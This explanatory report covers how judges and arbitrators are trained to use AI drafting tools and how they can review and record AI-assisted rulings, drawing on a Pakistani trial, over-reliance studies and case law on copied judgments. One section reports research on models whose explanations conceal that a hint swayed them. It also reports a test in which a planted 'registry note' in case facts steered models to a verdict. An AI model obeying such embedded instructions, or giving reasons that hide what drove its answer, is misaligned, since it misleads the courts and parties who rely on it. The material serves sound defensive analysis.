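The gap between 212 and 25 prompts somewhat overstates the effect of the training, because most of the targeted judges got JudgeGPT five to 11 months before the generic group and their homework required them to use AI. But 40 weeks after getting access, targeted judges had averaged more than 200 prompts each, and generic judges fewer than 50. The targeted group also had technical support throughout the course, so the lectures may not explain the whole difference.

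Most judges did not keep using the tool. It had 1,531 registered accounts, but the number of active users peaked at 692 in March 2025 and had fallen to 234 by May 2026. Some may have moved to other chatbots. Even in the control group, 55% of the judges who answered the later survey said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week.

Compared with the generic course, targeted training shifted judges' use of AI towards improving text and summarising documents, and away from open legal questions. This is probably the trial's most encouraging result, because a judge can check an edited paragraph against the original much faster than an answer to a general question about bail.

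Mehmood and colleagues also looked for what they call substantive AI delegation, in which a judge supplies the facts and leaves the decision, the reasoning or the writing of the opinion largely to the AI. One judge, for example, asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. About a fifth of all prompts were of this kind, although the lecturers in both courses had covered the limits of AI.

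The researchers compare delegation between the groups only in a chart, without giving the figures. They conclude that targeted training led judges more often to decide for themselves and then have the tool carry out the decision. But judges who delegate in a smaller share of their prompts can still delegate more often if they write more prompts. For example, if judges with targeted training delegated in 20% of their 212 prompts each, and those with generic training in 40% of their 25, the first group would have delegated about 42 times each and the second ten.

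To estimate whether training helped judges resolve more cases, the researchers compared districts where many judges took the first targeted course, in March 2024, with districts where few or none did, because court statistics were available only by district. In the median district, about 20% of judges had taken the course. The researchers estimate that such a district resolves 1,848 more cases a year than it would with no trained judges, or 6.3% of the average of about 29,200.

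That estimate is hard to reconcile with how little judges used the tool. The researchers calculate that it implies each trained judge resolved about 462 more cases a year, an increase of a third. Over 40 weeks, that is roughly 355 extra cases per judge. Judges entered only a little over 200 prompts each, so each prompt would have had to produce more than one extra resolved case on average.

The comparison between districts is also weaker than the comparison between judges. The number of judges who took the course in each district depended partly on how many had volunteered, which was not random. The number of cases closed nationally rose by 50% between 2023 and 2024, from 3.3 million to almost 5 million, so a small difference between districts in that rise could look like an effect of the course. One table also lists values of up to 48 for the share of judges trained, which can't exceed 1.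 That may only be a mislabelled count, but the 6.3% should be confirmed with data from later years before a court relies on it.

Appeal rates hardly changed. The average was about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, and the estimated fall in the median district was less than 0.2. These figures count appeals within the trial courts, and Mehmood and colleagues say it may take years before they can study how often higher courts reverse the decisions.

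To measure quality, the researchers had an LLM compare rulings that the same judge wrote before and after the course. It preferred the later ruling in about 59% of comparisons for targeted judges and 42% for the control group, a difference that is only weakly significant. Two Pakistani lawyers who rated 90 of the pairs agreed with the LLM about 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. The LLM is therefore about as good a guide as a lawyer, but chance alone would produce 50% agreement. An LLM may also prefer prose that another LLM has polished. None of the raters checked the rulings against the case files, so a ruling they preferred could still get the facts wrong.

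The trial did not test whether judges accepted wrong answers. The researchers did not give them deliberate errors, and they classified the judges' prompts without looking at JudgeGPT's replies. A judge who checked every footnote and one who pasted every answer into a ruling could have left identical records. The training taught caution but also led judges to use JudgeGPT far more, so they could have accepted fewer or more wrong answers in total.

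### Whether warnings, practice and feedback reduce over-reliance

In laboratory experiments on over-reliance on AI, mostly with students and online volunteers, warnings alone have done poorly. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered difficult questions, including logic problems from the American law school admission test. They then saw an LLM's advice with one of three safeguards, such as a disclaimer, and could change their answer. The safeguards reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad.

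Explaining how LLMs work may not reduce over-reliance. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some high school students a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this rate, and it led students to ignore more of the correct suggestions.

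*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of an LLM in a science task. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI tool when writing if they were told it may have values of its own. For a judge, using fewer AI suggestions is an improvement only if the rejected suggestions were bad.

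Training on automation bias has had partial success. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues taught some students about the bias and the errors it causes before a simulated flight task. These students were less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the computer, but just as likely to miss events that the computer failed to report. Such training would do little to help judges notice what an AI summary leaves out.

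Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the computer make mistakes, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen the mistakes later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, but still not all of it. The sample is tiny, but the experiment compares the two methods a court could use in its own training, warning people about mistakes and showing them examples.

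A survey of 380 Indian law students in the same study by John and colleagues fits this result. Students who had come across invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Careful students may find more fake citations, so the survey can't show that the experience made them careful. Knowing about the penalties was apparently not enough to make students check carefully, since 81.6% of all the students knew that citing invented cases could lead to contempt of court.

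Feedback can help some people and harm others. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions with AI advice, and gave some of them a tutorial that revealed where the advice was wrong. The tutorial helped people who had overestimated their own ability and had been ignoring good advice to rely on the AI more appropriately. But it may have had the opposite effect on people who had underestimated themselves. A confident senior judge and a nervous new clerk might therefore need different feedback.

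Military training may also reduce over-reliance on AI without eliminating under-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US Army cadets at West Point with the general public. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets also differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so training may not explain the gap.

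These experiments show why a course should not count only the wrong answers that people reject. A simple score takes both kinds of mistake into account:

*discernment* = *share of wrong answers rejected* − *share of right answers rejected*

Suppose a judge reviews 20 AI answers, five of them wrong. The judge's score is the percentage of wrong answers rejected minus the percentage of right answers rejected, so someone who rejected answers at random would score about zero. Before training, the judge rejects one wrong answer (20%) and one of the 15 right ones (7%), for a score of 13 points. After a frightening lecture, the judge rejects three wrong answers (60%) and eight right ones (53%), for a score of seven. The judge now catches three times as many errors but is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With only five wrong answers, one lucky catch adds 20 points, so a court should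 use the score to compare courses, not to grade individual judges.

### Courses that courts and arbitrators already use

The two Pakistani courses are useful to compare because they had the same judges, academy and number of lectures. A third example is *AI and the Rule of Law*, a free online course that UNESCO and its partners launched in 2022 for judges and others who work in justice systems.

| | Targeted course, Pakistan | Generic course, Pakistan | UNESCO's online course |
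|---|---|---|---|
| How the tool fails | Limits of JudgeGPT, with practice in checking its answers | General lectures on machine learning | How justice systems use AI, including online courts |
| Bias in the output | Risks of bias in the tool | Biases of AI in general | Algorithmic bias, human rights and ethics |
| The judge's own deference | Repeated advice to verify and double-check | Limits of AI in general | Not a main topic |
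| Evidence of effect | Much more use, and a shift to tasks that are easier to check | Little use of JudgeGPT | No comparable trial |

UNESCO's course, which predates ChatGPT, is probably the most useful of the three for an official deciding whether a court should buy a risk assessment tool, but the least useful for a judge who has to finish working on an AI draft that afternoon. The targeted course comes closest to a judge's daily work, but the researchers don't report any exercise in which judges found out how often they accepted a wrong answer. Adding one would have taken up perhaps one of the six lectures.

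The AAA's special training for arbitrators in its AI cases has a sensible focus, because they all review the same kind of output from the same system. The AAA could show whether the training works by reporting how many errors the arbitrators catch in test awards.

Arbitrators who work alone have no academy to set this up, but two of them could do it for each other. Each would take an old case, have an AI summarise it, change a few facts in the summary and give it to the other to review.

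### What happens when junior staff stop drafting

Reviewing a memo written by AI takes skills that most lawyers learned by writing memos themselves. A law clerk who has spent a week searching testimony for one remark knows how easily a summary can miss it. If AI writes the first drafts from the day clerks start work, they may never learn this, and some of them will be judges in 20 years.

There is little direct evidence on whether using AI erodes lawyers' skills, but there is some on doctors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations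 they did without AI. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

Good answers from an AI don't necessarily teach people to find the answers themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged whether news items were real, first alone, then with a chatbot, then alone again. They did much better with the chatbot, but their accuracy in the final unaided round declined steadily over four weeks. The researchers think dependence or tiredness within each session caused at least part of the decline.

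Loss of skill would also make over-reliance worse. In the mammogram experiment, wrong advice misled inexperienced readers the most. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, found that those further along in training were much less prone to automation bias. A court that saves money by letting AI do the junior work may therefore later need more careful review from people who are less able to provide it.

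The opposite view is that skills change with tools, and that clerks who no longer write routine memos can spend the time learning to question a record. That may be right, but clerks can keep practising memo writing while the court keeps most of the time saved. If a clerk writes 40 memos a year and AI saves three hours on each, writing every fifth memo without AI would take an extra 24 hours a year, about three working days, and preserve 80% of the saving.

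The unaided memos would be most useful early on, so a judge might ask the clerk to write the first eight memos without AI and spread the remaining unaided ones over later years. After each unaided memo, the clerk could generate an AI memo on the same question and compare the two. The clerk would learn some law from any authority that only the AI found, and something about the tool from any fact that the AI missed. The judge would also have a sample of unaided work from each year and could see whether it was getting better or worse.

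### A sample half-day session

The following session is for about 12 judges and clerks, or arbitrators and tribunal secretaries. It needs the AI tool they use, two closed case files of about 30 pages each, and ten AI answers about each file. Three answers in each set should be wrong. One might misstate a date, one might cite a real case for a point it did not decide, and one might leave out an important fact.

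| Time | Activity | What each person produces |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:35 | Review the first file and its ten AI answers alone | A decision to accept or reject each answer, with a reason |
| 9:35–10:00 | See the correct answers and one's own results in private, then discuss the errors as a group | A note of one error missed and where the evidence was |
| 10:00–10:40 | Put questions about recently changed law to the tool, predicting each time whether it will be right | A list of topics on which the tool fails |
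| 10:40–10:55 | Break | |
| 10:55–11:30 | Change a party's name or the side that is asking, and compare the summaries | One slanted sentence, with a correction |
| 11:30–12:05 | Write a short provisional view of a disputed issue, then read an AI draft that reaches the opposite result | A note of what changed and which evidence justified it |
| 12:05–12:40 | Review the second file and its ten AI answers alone | The same decisions as in the first review |
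| 12:40–13:00 | Compare the two sets of results | One change to make in chambers the next day |

Participants do the first review before any teaching, and the trainer should not tell them that the material contains errors, because people who expect mistakes search harder than they normally would. To be fair to participants, the trainer can tell them beforehand that the purpose of some exercises will become clear only afterwards, and promise that nobody else will see their individual results.

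Half the group should start with file A and half with file B, then swap. Otherwise an easier second file would look like learning. With 12 people and three wrong answers per file, the group makes 36 decisions about wrong answers in each review. If it catches 14 wrong answers in the first review and 24 in the second, without rejecting more right answers, the session has probably helped, at least in the short term.

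By the second review, everyone knows that the answers may contain errors, so suspicion alone may explain part of the improvement. The trainer should therefore repeat the exercise about three months later with a new file, during an ordinary working week and without a lecture first. If the group catches only 14 again, the court would do better to replace the half-day with a 30-minute exercise every month.

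## How to review AI-assisted reasoning before signing it

A reviewer trained to catch fake cases and wrong dates can still sign a draft that reaches the right result for a bad reason. In the Texas voting-rights case that Judge Rodriguez describes in *Judging AI*, the two sides disagreed about how strictly the court should test a limit on canvassing near mail-in ballots. Rodriguez and the AI tool Merlin both applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard. But Merlin had no legal database, and Rodriguez suspects it used that standard only because the plaintiffs, who proposed it, had filed more briefs than the defendants.

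Anyone who compared only the results would have found nothing to correct, but in the next case the side with more briefs might be wrong about the law. Reviewing the reasoning therefore means checking whether the facts and law in a draft support its conclusion, and whether the judge would give the same reasons for it.

### What written reasons are for

In *Cormier v. Carty* (1980), the highest court of Massachusetts gave three purposes for requiring trial judges to write findings. The requirement is meant to improve judges' decisions by making them put their reasoning into words as they decide, to show the parties that the judge has considered their claims, and to let an appeal court see why the judge ruled as they did. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) collects this and many other cases on judges who copy from the parties.

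Sir Stephen Sedley, an English appeal judge, wrote in 2013 that the main function of a reasoned judgment is arguably to explain to the unsuccessful party why they lost (reported in UK Human Rights Blog, *Electronic plagiarism?*, 2013). If the sales manager loses her case, she needs to know whether the judge disbelieved her about the "fresh blood" remark, or believed her but thought the remark had nothing to do with her dismissal. Her lawyer needs to know too, because appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's assessment of a witness but may be more willing to question what the judge inferred from the remark.

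An AI draft can inform the losing party and the appeal court, provided it gives the judge's actual reasons. If the judge disbelieved the sales manager but signed a draft that relied on the other ground, the ruling would mislead them both. It is less clear that an AI draft can discipline the judge's thinking, because the judge receives finished reasoning.

### Is it enough to approve a draft?

In *Beyond “Human in the Loop”*, Louisiana appeal judge Scott Schlegel objects to the common assurance that an AI-drafted judicial opinion is safe as long as a human reviews and approves it. He thinks this assurance misunderstands both legal expertise and the role of judges. He has often urged lawyers to keep a human in the loop, but now worries that people take this to mean any human, when the reviewer's quality and experience matter.

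Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write". The result seemed right at the hearing, but they can't write a paragraph that reaches it from the evidence. A judge who starts from an LLM's finished draft may never run into that difficulty, because the LLM can produce a fluent paragraph for either result.

The usual defence of signing AI-assisted reasoning is that judges have signed their clerks' drafts for generations. A judge who reads a clerk's draft sceptically, checks the evidence and sends it back twice has probably tested the decision as well as many judges who write their own. Some people also find flaws more easily in someone else's writing than in their own.

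The reply is hard to test on clerks' drafts, because chambers keep them private. But courts have often had to decide whether a ruling that copied from one side's lawyers really stated the judge's own reasons.

### How three courts treat copied reasons

In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a schoolteacher claimed that a North Carolina city had refused to hire her as its recreation director because she was a woman. After a trial, the judge issued a short memorandum in her favour and asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings. The city objected to the draft at length, and her lawyer replied. The judge then issued findings that differed considerably from the draft.

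A federal appeal court thought this procedure called for close scrutiny and reversed the decision. The US Supreme Court disagreed, holding that even findings a judge adopts word for word are the trial court's own. An appeal court may reverse them only if they are "clearly erroneous", meaning that the appeal judges have a firm conviction that the trial judge made a mistake. The Court also criticised judges who copy findings verbatim, especially conclusions without citations to the record (the full opinion is on FindLaw). But in this case the judge had set the framework, the city had been able to respond and the final text had changed, so the Court saw no reason to doubt that the findings were the judge's "own considered conclusions".

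American courts have since limited that ruling. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), an appeal court refused to apply it to a judge who had copied almost an entire opinion from the winning side. The court held that an opinion differs from findings of fact because it is supposed to prove to the parties that the judge worked through their arguments. In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), the Supreme Court noted that it had never approved findings that a judge requested privately from one side, that the other side had no chance to criticise, or that contained signs the judge may not have read them. The order in that case discussed statements by a witness who had never testified.

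Canada's leading case involved far more copying than *Anderson*. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a mother and son had won $4 million in damages over complications at his birth. According to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013), the trial judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons almost word for word from the plaintiffs' closing submissions without saying so.

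The Supreme Court of Canada held that the copying did not invalidate the judgment. Courts presume that judges have done their job impartially, and a party needs strong evidence to rebut this. The test is whether a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would conclude that the judge had failed to consider the issues and decide them independently. Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself* (2013) quotes passages in which the Court gave little weight to the missing attribution, since a judge can credit a source without thinking about what it says. Evidence of independent thought included paragraphs the judge had written himself and findings he had made against the plaintiffs, according to the law firm commentary *SCC Greenlights Judicial Borrowing* (Bennett Jones, 2013). The Court still found serious errors in the reasoning and left only one defendant liable.

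The English Court of Appeal decided *Crinion v IG Markets* within days of *Cojocaru*. A father and son disputed their liability for trading losses of more than €2 million. The trial judge had edited the Word file of the trading firm's closing argument into his judgment, 94% of which came from the firm's lawyer. On appeal, Lord Justice Underhill called this "thoroughly bad practice", but the court dismissed the appeal because the judge had added just enough of his own material to show that he had engaged with the defence.

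A judge in England may use one side's text, with proper acknowledgement, even for the reasons that decide the case, according to New Law Journal's *Judgment* (2013). But the judge must make clear that they have fully considered the other side's submissions and applied their own judgment. The Crinions' lawyers had argued that the impression a judgment gives matters because nobody can know whether the judge really thought independently (The Irish Times, *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses*). Underhill accepted that the judge had thought for himself, but criticised him largely for the impression he gave.

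### Do the tests work for AI text?

The reply about clerks is right that none of the three courts requires judges to write every word themselves. The Canadian court mentions paragraphs borrowed from "a helpful law clerk". By the same reasoning, a judgment would not be invalid merely because an LLM drafted it. But AI makes each of these tests less effective at revealing a judge who did not think.

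In *Anderson*, the city had read the proposed findings and objected to them before the judge adopted any. Normally only the judge and staff see an AI draft, so an AI draft is closer to the situation *Jefferson* left open. The comparison isn't exact, because an LLM has no stake in the result and a clerk's draft is private too. The "clearly erroneous" test applies to AI-drafted findings as easily as to any others, but it covers only the findings, not how the judge reached them. If the evidence could support either of two findings, an appeal court will uphold the one in the judgment, even if the judge barely looked at it.

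The Canadian test also applies in principle, but few parties could meet it. In *Cojocaru* and *Crinion*, the losing side could prove the copying by comparing the judgment with the winner's submissions. Sedley remarked that information technology had made such copying embarrassingly easy to prove. If an LLM restates one side's brief in neutral prose, there is no matching wording to find. If Merlin did adopt the plaintiffs' standard because they had filed more briefs, comparing the texts would not have proved it. A fake case or an imaginary witness could still be strong evidence, but a biased selection of real facts usually would not be.

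LLMs most weaken the safeguard in *Crinion*, where Lord Justice Longmore wanted judges who use one side's text to set out the other side's case and give reasons for rejecting it. An LLM can write such a paragraph for every losing argument in seconds, so the paragraph no longer shows that the judge considered the argument.

Two of the less famous cases in LLRX's collection are more useful to a judge who works with AI than the famous ones. In one, *Clifford v. Klein* (1983), Maine's highest court set aside a judgment because the trial judge had asked the winning side's lawyer to draft findings without explaining why that side had won. The evidence was long and partly conflicting, so the lawyer could not have guessed the judge's reasoning. A judge who tells an LLM only to "draft a ruling for the defendant" makes the same mistake.

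In *Andre v. Bendix* (1985), a judge adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of one side's brief. That side pointed to about 94 places where the judge had changed the text, which convinced the appeal court that the judge had read it. But the court still ruled that the findings were inadequate, and noted that they even referred to numbered "Facts" that appeared nowhere in the decision. Edits to an AI draft can therefore show that a judge read it, but not that the judge tested its reasoning.

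The comparison with clerks also assumes that the judge can find out what reasoning led to the draft's conclusion. This is often possible with a clerk, but much less so with an LLM.

### Why an LLM's explanation may not show how it reached its answer

Researchers distinguish *plausible* explanations, which seem reasonable to a reader, from *faithful* ones, which reflect how the system reached its answer. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that in law, an unfaithful explanation can look principled while hiding biased or arbitrary patterns.

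An LLM produces an explanation in the same way as any other text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that the model does this without access to information about how it reached its prediction. Asking for a *chain of thought*, which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer, doesn't fully solve the problem. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines cases in which a model's answer is in effect fixed before it writes the first step.

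In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether models' explanations mention what changed their answers. He gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints that pointed to a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and was 53.9% overall for hints that invited the model to agree with someone's view.

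In a keyword search, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their working notes but in only about 28.6% of their final answers, which are what users normally read. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. The final answers may also omit it because they are shorter and leave out most of the working. In either case, a judge whose question hints at the expected result may get a draft that follows the hint and cites only legal reasons.

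In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested models' legal reasoning by changing the law and keeping the facts the same. In one test, models decided whether the facts of a human rights case violated Article 8 of the European Convention, on private and family life, and then whether they violated Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. Across all the tests, the models named the correct legal authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. But switching between Articles 8 and 3 changed the verdict in only 31.0% to 58.6% of cases, depending on the model.

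Some of those unchanged verdicts were correct, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues also ran cases where the correct answers differed, and they report that the gap remained. Another of their tests is less convincing. They replaced a precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text alone, and the models' answers changed at most 21.7% of the time. A careful lawyer might also have kept the same answer, because the text still described the legal point. Each comparison used only 30 cases per model, and courts may use more capable systems than the largest model tested, which had 70 billion parameters.

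In the same study, researchers added a fake "registry note" to the case facts, instructing the model to find a violation. Five models did so in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases, though they would have reached some of those verdicts without the note. A party could hide a similar instruction in an exhibit, and the AI's draft might give respectable reasons for the verdict it was told to reach.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanations helped other models predict its behavior. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, so studies like Young's may underestimate how faithful models' reasoning is. An LLM's explanation therefore contains some information about how the model reached its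 answer, but a judge shouldn't treat it as a record of that process.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful reasoning. In the first, the steps contain gaps or contradictions, which a careful reviewer can find. In the second, the LLM builds a coherent argument around an answer it had already reached, and the text may show no sign of this.

Human judges rationalise too, and their published reasons may be incomplete. But the parties are entitled to a judge who has thought about the issues, and a judge can think about an argument wherever it came from. The reviewer should therefore ask whether the argument is sound, rather than try to work out what happened inside the model. If every step is sound and convinces the judge, the judge can fairly adopt the reasons. But checking the argument doesn't reveal what the LLM left out, so the reviewer also has to work from sources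 other than the draft.

### The review, step by step

The following order suits a contested ruling. It applies equally to an arbitrator, who must not delegate the decision.

| Step | What the reviewer does | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Provisional view | Reads the parties' submissions, then writes down the issue and a likely answer before opening the draft | A result that the reviewer would not have reached alone |
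| 2. Facts | Finds the page that proves each important fact, and looks for evidence against it | Invented, misdated or missing facts |
| 3. Authorities | Opens every cited case or statute and reads the relevant passage | Fake cases, false quotations and misstated rulings |
| 4. Arguments | Lists each party's arguments from the submissions, then looks for the answer to each in the draft | Arguments that the draft omits or weakens |
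| 5. Inferences | Writes out the rule, the facts it requires and the conclusion | A conclusion that does not follow |
| 6. Fair hearing | Marks every ground that no party raised | A point the parties had no chance to address |
| 7. Contrary draft | Prepares the strongest ruling for the other side | Reasons that looked convincing only because they stood alone |
| 8. Restatement | Closes the draft and the tool, and explains the decision in a few sentences | Reasons the reviewer has accepted without understanding |

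The provisional view has to come first because the experiments on deciding first suggest that people are less independent once they have seen the AI's answer. The list in step 4 has to come from the submissions because an LLM that has missed an argument will also leave it out of its own summary, and the draft will then seem complete when checked against that summary.

The steps take very different amounts of time. Software can look up citations, and a clerk can trace facts to the record, but the judge should do steps 1, 5 and 8 personally. A failure at any step can end the review early. For example, if two of the cited cases don't exist, starting the draft again is usually quicker than repairing it.

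A second LLM is probably not reliable enough to do the whole review. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, using the entrance exam for Poland's public procurement tribunal. Three LLMs did reasonably well on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the part that required a written judgment. LLMs that graded the answers often disagreed with the official examiners. Newer models would probably do better, but the results suggest that LLMs are better at recalling the law than at writing or grading a reasoned decision.

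### A claim filed eight days late

Suppose the law gives a debt buyer four years from a borrower's last payment to sue her. She made that payment on 12 March 2021, and the company filed its claim on 20 March 2025. She argues that this was too late. The company's only response is that the four years began on 30 March 2021, when the original lender recorded the payment.

The judge's AI tool drafts a ruling for the company. The draft correctly rejects the argument about the books, but then finds on another ground that the claim was filed in time. It cites an appeal decision holding that the four years run from the lender's demand if the loan contract lets the lender demand the whole balance early. The lender sent the borrower such a demand on 5 April 2021. If the four years run from that date, the company filed 16 days before the deadline.

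Before opening the draft, the judge reads the two submissions and works out the deadline. The four years from the last payment ended on Wednesday, 12 March 2025, so no weekend extended the deadline and the claim was eight days late. The judge writes a note, "Too late, unless the date in the lender's books counts." When the draft reaches a different result, the judge can see that it needs an explanation, though it might have seemed obvious without the note.

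The facts pass this check because the borrower's bank statement confirms the payment date, the court's stamp confirms the filing date, and the lender's letter is in the file. Checking the facts can expose errors even in wording that many judges have used before. In *Prowell v. State* (2001), Indiana's highest court found that a ruling had reused language from another case and wrongly described new evidence about a prisoner's mental illness as "more of the same".

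The authorities also pass the check. The appeal decision is real and still good law, and the draft quotes it accurately, including the condition about the contract. A court that checked only citations, as some have started to do after publishing orders that cited fake cases, would now sign the ruling.

The draft also responds to both parties' arguments. It explains why the date in the lender's books doesn't matter. It answers the borrower's point that the claim was late, but relies on something she has never had the chance to dispute. The judge notes this for step 6.

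The reasoning fails when the judge writes it out:

- Rule: if the contract lets the lender demand the whole balance early, the four years run from the demand.
- Fact required: this contract lets the lender do that.
- Conclusion: the four years began on 5 April 2021.

The draft contains the rule and the conclusion, but no finding on whether the contract allowed the lender to demand the whole balance. The letter proves only that the lender demanded it. The judge reads the contract and finds no clause allowing the demand, so the case doesn't apply.

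Merlin's first draft in the Texas case had a similar gap. It stated that the plaintiffs were entitled to sue because many of the organisations had shown one of four kinds of harm. As Rodriguez points out in *Judging AI*, this did not establish which of them, if any, could challenge the canvassing limit. General statements like this are easy to accept because each is true of somebody in the case.

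The draft would fail the fair-hearing check even if the contract had contained the clause. Neither side had argued that the four years ran from the demand, so the borrower had no reason to discuss the contract's terms. Given the chance, she might have shown that the lender had withdrawn the demand or sent it to the wrong address. Legal systems differ on how freely a judge may raise a new point of law, but a judge who wants to rely on one should generally let both sides respond first. An arbitrator who skips that step may also make the award harder to enforce.

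Dominguez Braswell warns that software designed to find gaps in a judge's thinking could push the judge beyond the record and the parties' arguments. She suggests limiting such software, for example to the parties' submissions. That limit would probably have prevented the error here, but it would also stop the tool from finding a good argument that a borrower without a lawyer had missed. A court might therefore prefer to let the tool raise new points if it labels them as new.

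Next, the judge prepares the contrary ruling. If the tool writes it, the judge should open a new session and not mention the first draft, because Young's results suggest that an LLM may follow a hint about the expected answer without acknowledging it. The contrary ruling takes three sentences: the borrower last paid on 12 March 2021, the company had four years from that date, and the date in the lender's books doesn't change when she paid. It doesn't rely on precedents the parties haven't seen or clauses that aren't in the contract.

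Finally, the judge closes everything and tries to defend the original draft aloud, but can't finish the sentence: "The claim is in time because the four years ran from the lender's letter, and they ran from the letter because the contract..." Judges who write their own opinions have the same difficulty when they can't put the reasons for a ruling into words, and explaining the draft aloud gives a judge who didn't write it some of the same check. In this case it only confirms what step 5 found, but it can also catch an argument that looked sound on paper and that the judge never really followed.

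The judge should therefore reject the draft and rule that the claim was late. If the contract had contained the clause, the right course would have been to tell both sides about the appeal decision, give them perhaps two weeks to respond, and then decide. The judge can still use AI to draft the new ruling, but this time the instructions should include the judge's reasons as well as the result.

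## Recording, disclosing and testing human review

If the contract in the late-claim example had contained the missing clause, and both sides had commented on it, a judge who read the contract and a judge who never opened it would have signed the same ruling. Readers couldn't tell from the ruling whether the judge had read the contract, so a party or an auditor who wants to know needs a record of what the judge did. Even a record of careful work doesn't show that the work catches errors, so the court also needs to test whether it does.

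### What to write down

Some judiciaries already require records of AI use. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* reports that trial courts in the Indian state of Kerala must keep a detailed audit of every use, including the tool and how a person verified its output. The policy bans AI for findings and judgments, so if courts follow it and record their use accurately, the entries should mostly be for translation, research and scheduling. SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) points out that the policy doesn't bind the High Court that wrote it.

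Brazil relies more on software. Under Resolution 615, which the CNJ adopted in March 2025, a court's internal system must automatically record when a judge uses generative AI to help write a decision. The court's case software must also display which models and versions it uses. For high-risk tools, the court must record how much human supervision went into the results.

An entry that only states "AI used" reveals nothing about the review. A more useful record of the late claim might look like this.

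| What to record | Example | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Court drafting tool, version 4.2 | Whether a known fault could have affected the ruling |
| Task | Draft a ruling on whether the claim was in time | Whether the court allows this use |
| Output | The unedited draft | What the reviewer had to catch |
| Reviewer | The judge, with a clerk for the citations | Who was responsible for each check |
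| Checks | Read the loan contract, found no clause allowing an early demand | Whether the reviewer looked beyond the draft |
| Changes | Opposite result, new reasons | How far the ruling departs from the draft |
| Time | Opened the draft at 10:05, rejected it at 11:10 | Whether a real review was possible |

Recording the tool's version matters because a provider can change the tool without the court doing anything. If version 4.2 turns out to misread contracts, the court can use the record to find the rulings that depended on it.

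The time spent on a review is the easiest entry to misread. Ninety seconds on a ten-page draft rules out a careful review, but 65 minutes doesn't prove one, because the judge may have been doing something else. The list of checks is better evidence because someone else can repeat them. The record must also distinguish between outputs that a reviewer accepted and outputs that nobody reached. If a court system marked unfinished items as satisfied, as the website in the Los Angeles trial did, it would show outputs as approved when the reviewer had only run out of time.

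Staff will neglect a form that takes ten minutes to complete. Software can fill in everything except the checks, which the reviewer needs to describe in a line or two.

### Finding out what staff used

Automatic logs cover only the court's own tools, so they would not have recorded the intern's use of ChatGPT in the CorMedix case. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in San Diego, requires disclosure in her *Chambers Guidelines for Use of Generative AI* (2025). Clerks who use an AI tool must tell her when they submit the work and be ready to explain how they used it. They may use only tools she has approved, and they must run every draft order through a citation checker before submitting it.

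The DC Courts, which serve Washington, D.C., let supervisors decide whether to set disclosure rules for their own teams. In Brazil, judges who buy a private AI subscription for work and managers whose staff use one must report it to the court. *Canadian Lawyer survey* (Mach, 2026) reports that only three of the 21 Canadian courts that answered a survey said they had rules for law clerks. The Superior Court of Quebec has no rules for its support staff because they work for the provincial government.

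Goddard's demand for an explanation is probably the most useful of these rules. A clerk who answers "I asked it when the four years began, then read the case it cited" has told the judge what to check. But the rule only works if clerks answer honestly, and Maranhão's survey in Brazil suggests that people keep quiet about using AI when they aren't sure it's allowed. It would help if judges asked about AI use for every draft, so that clerks don't feel they are admitting wrongdoing when they say yes.

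### Records and the secrecy of deliberation

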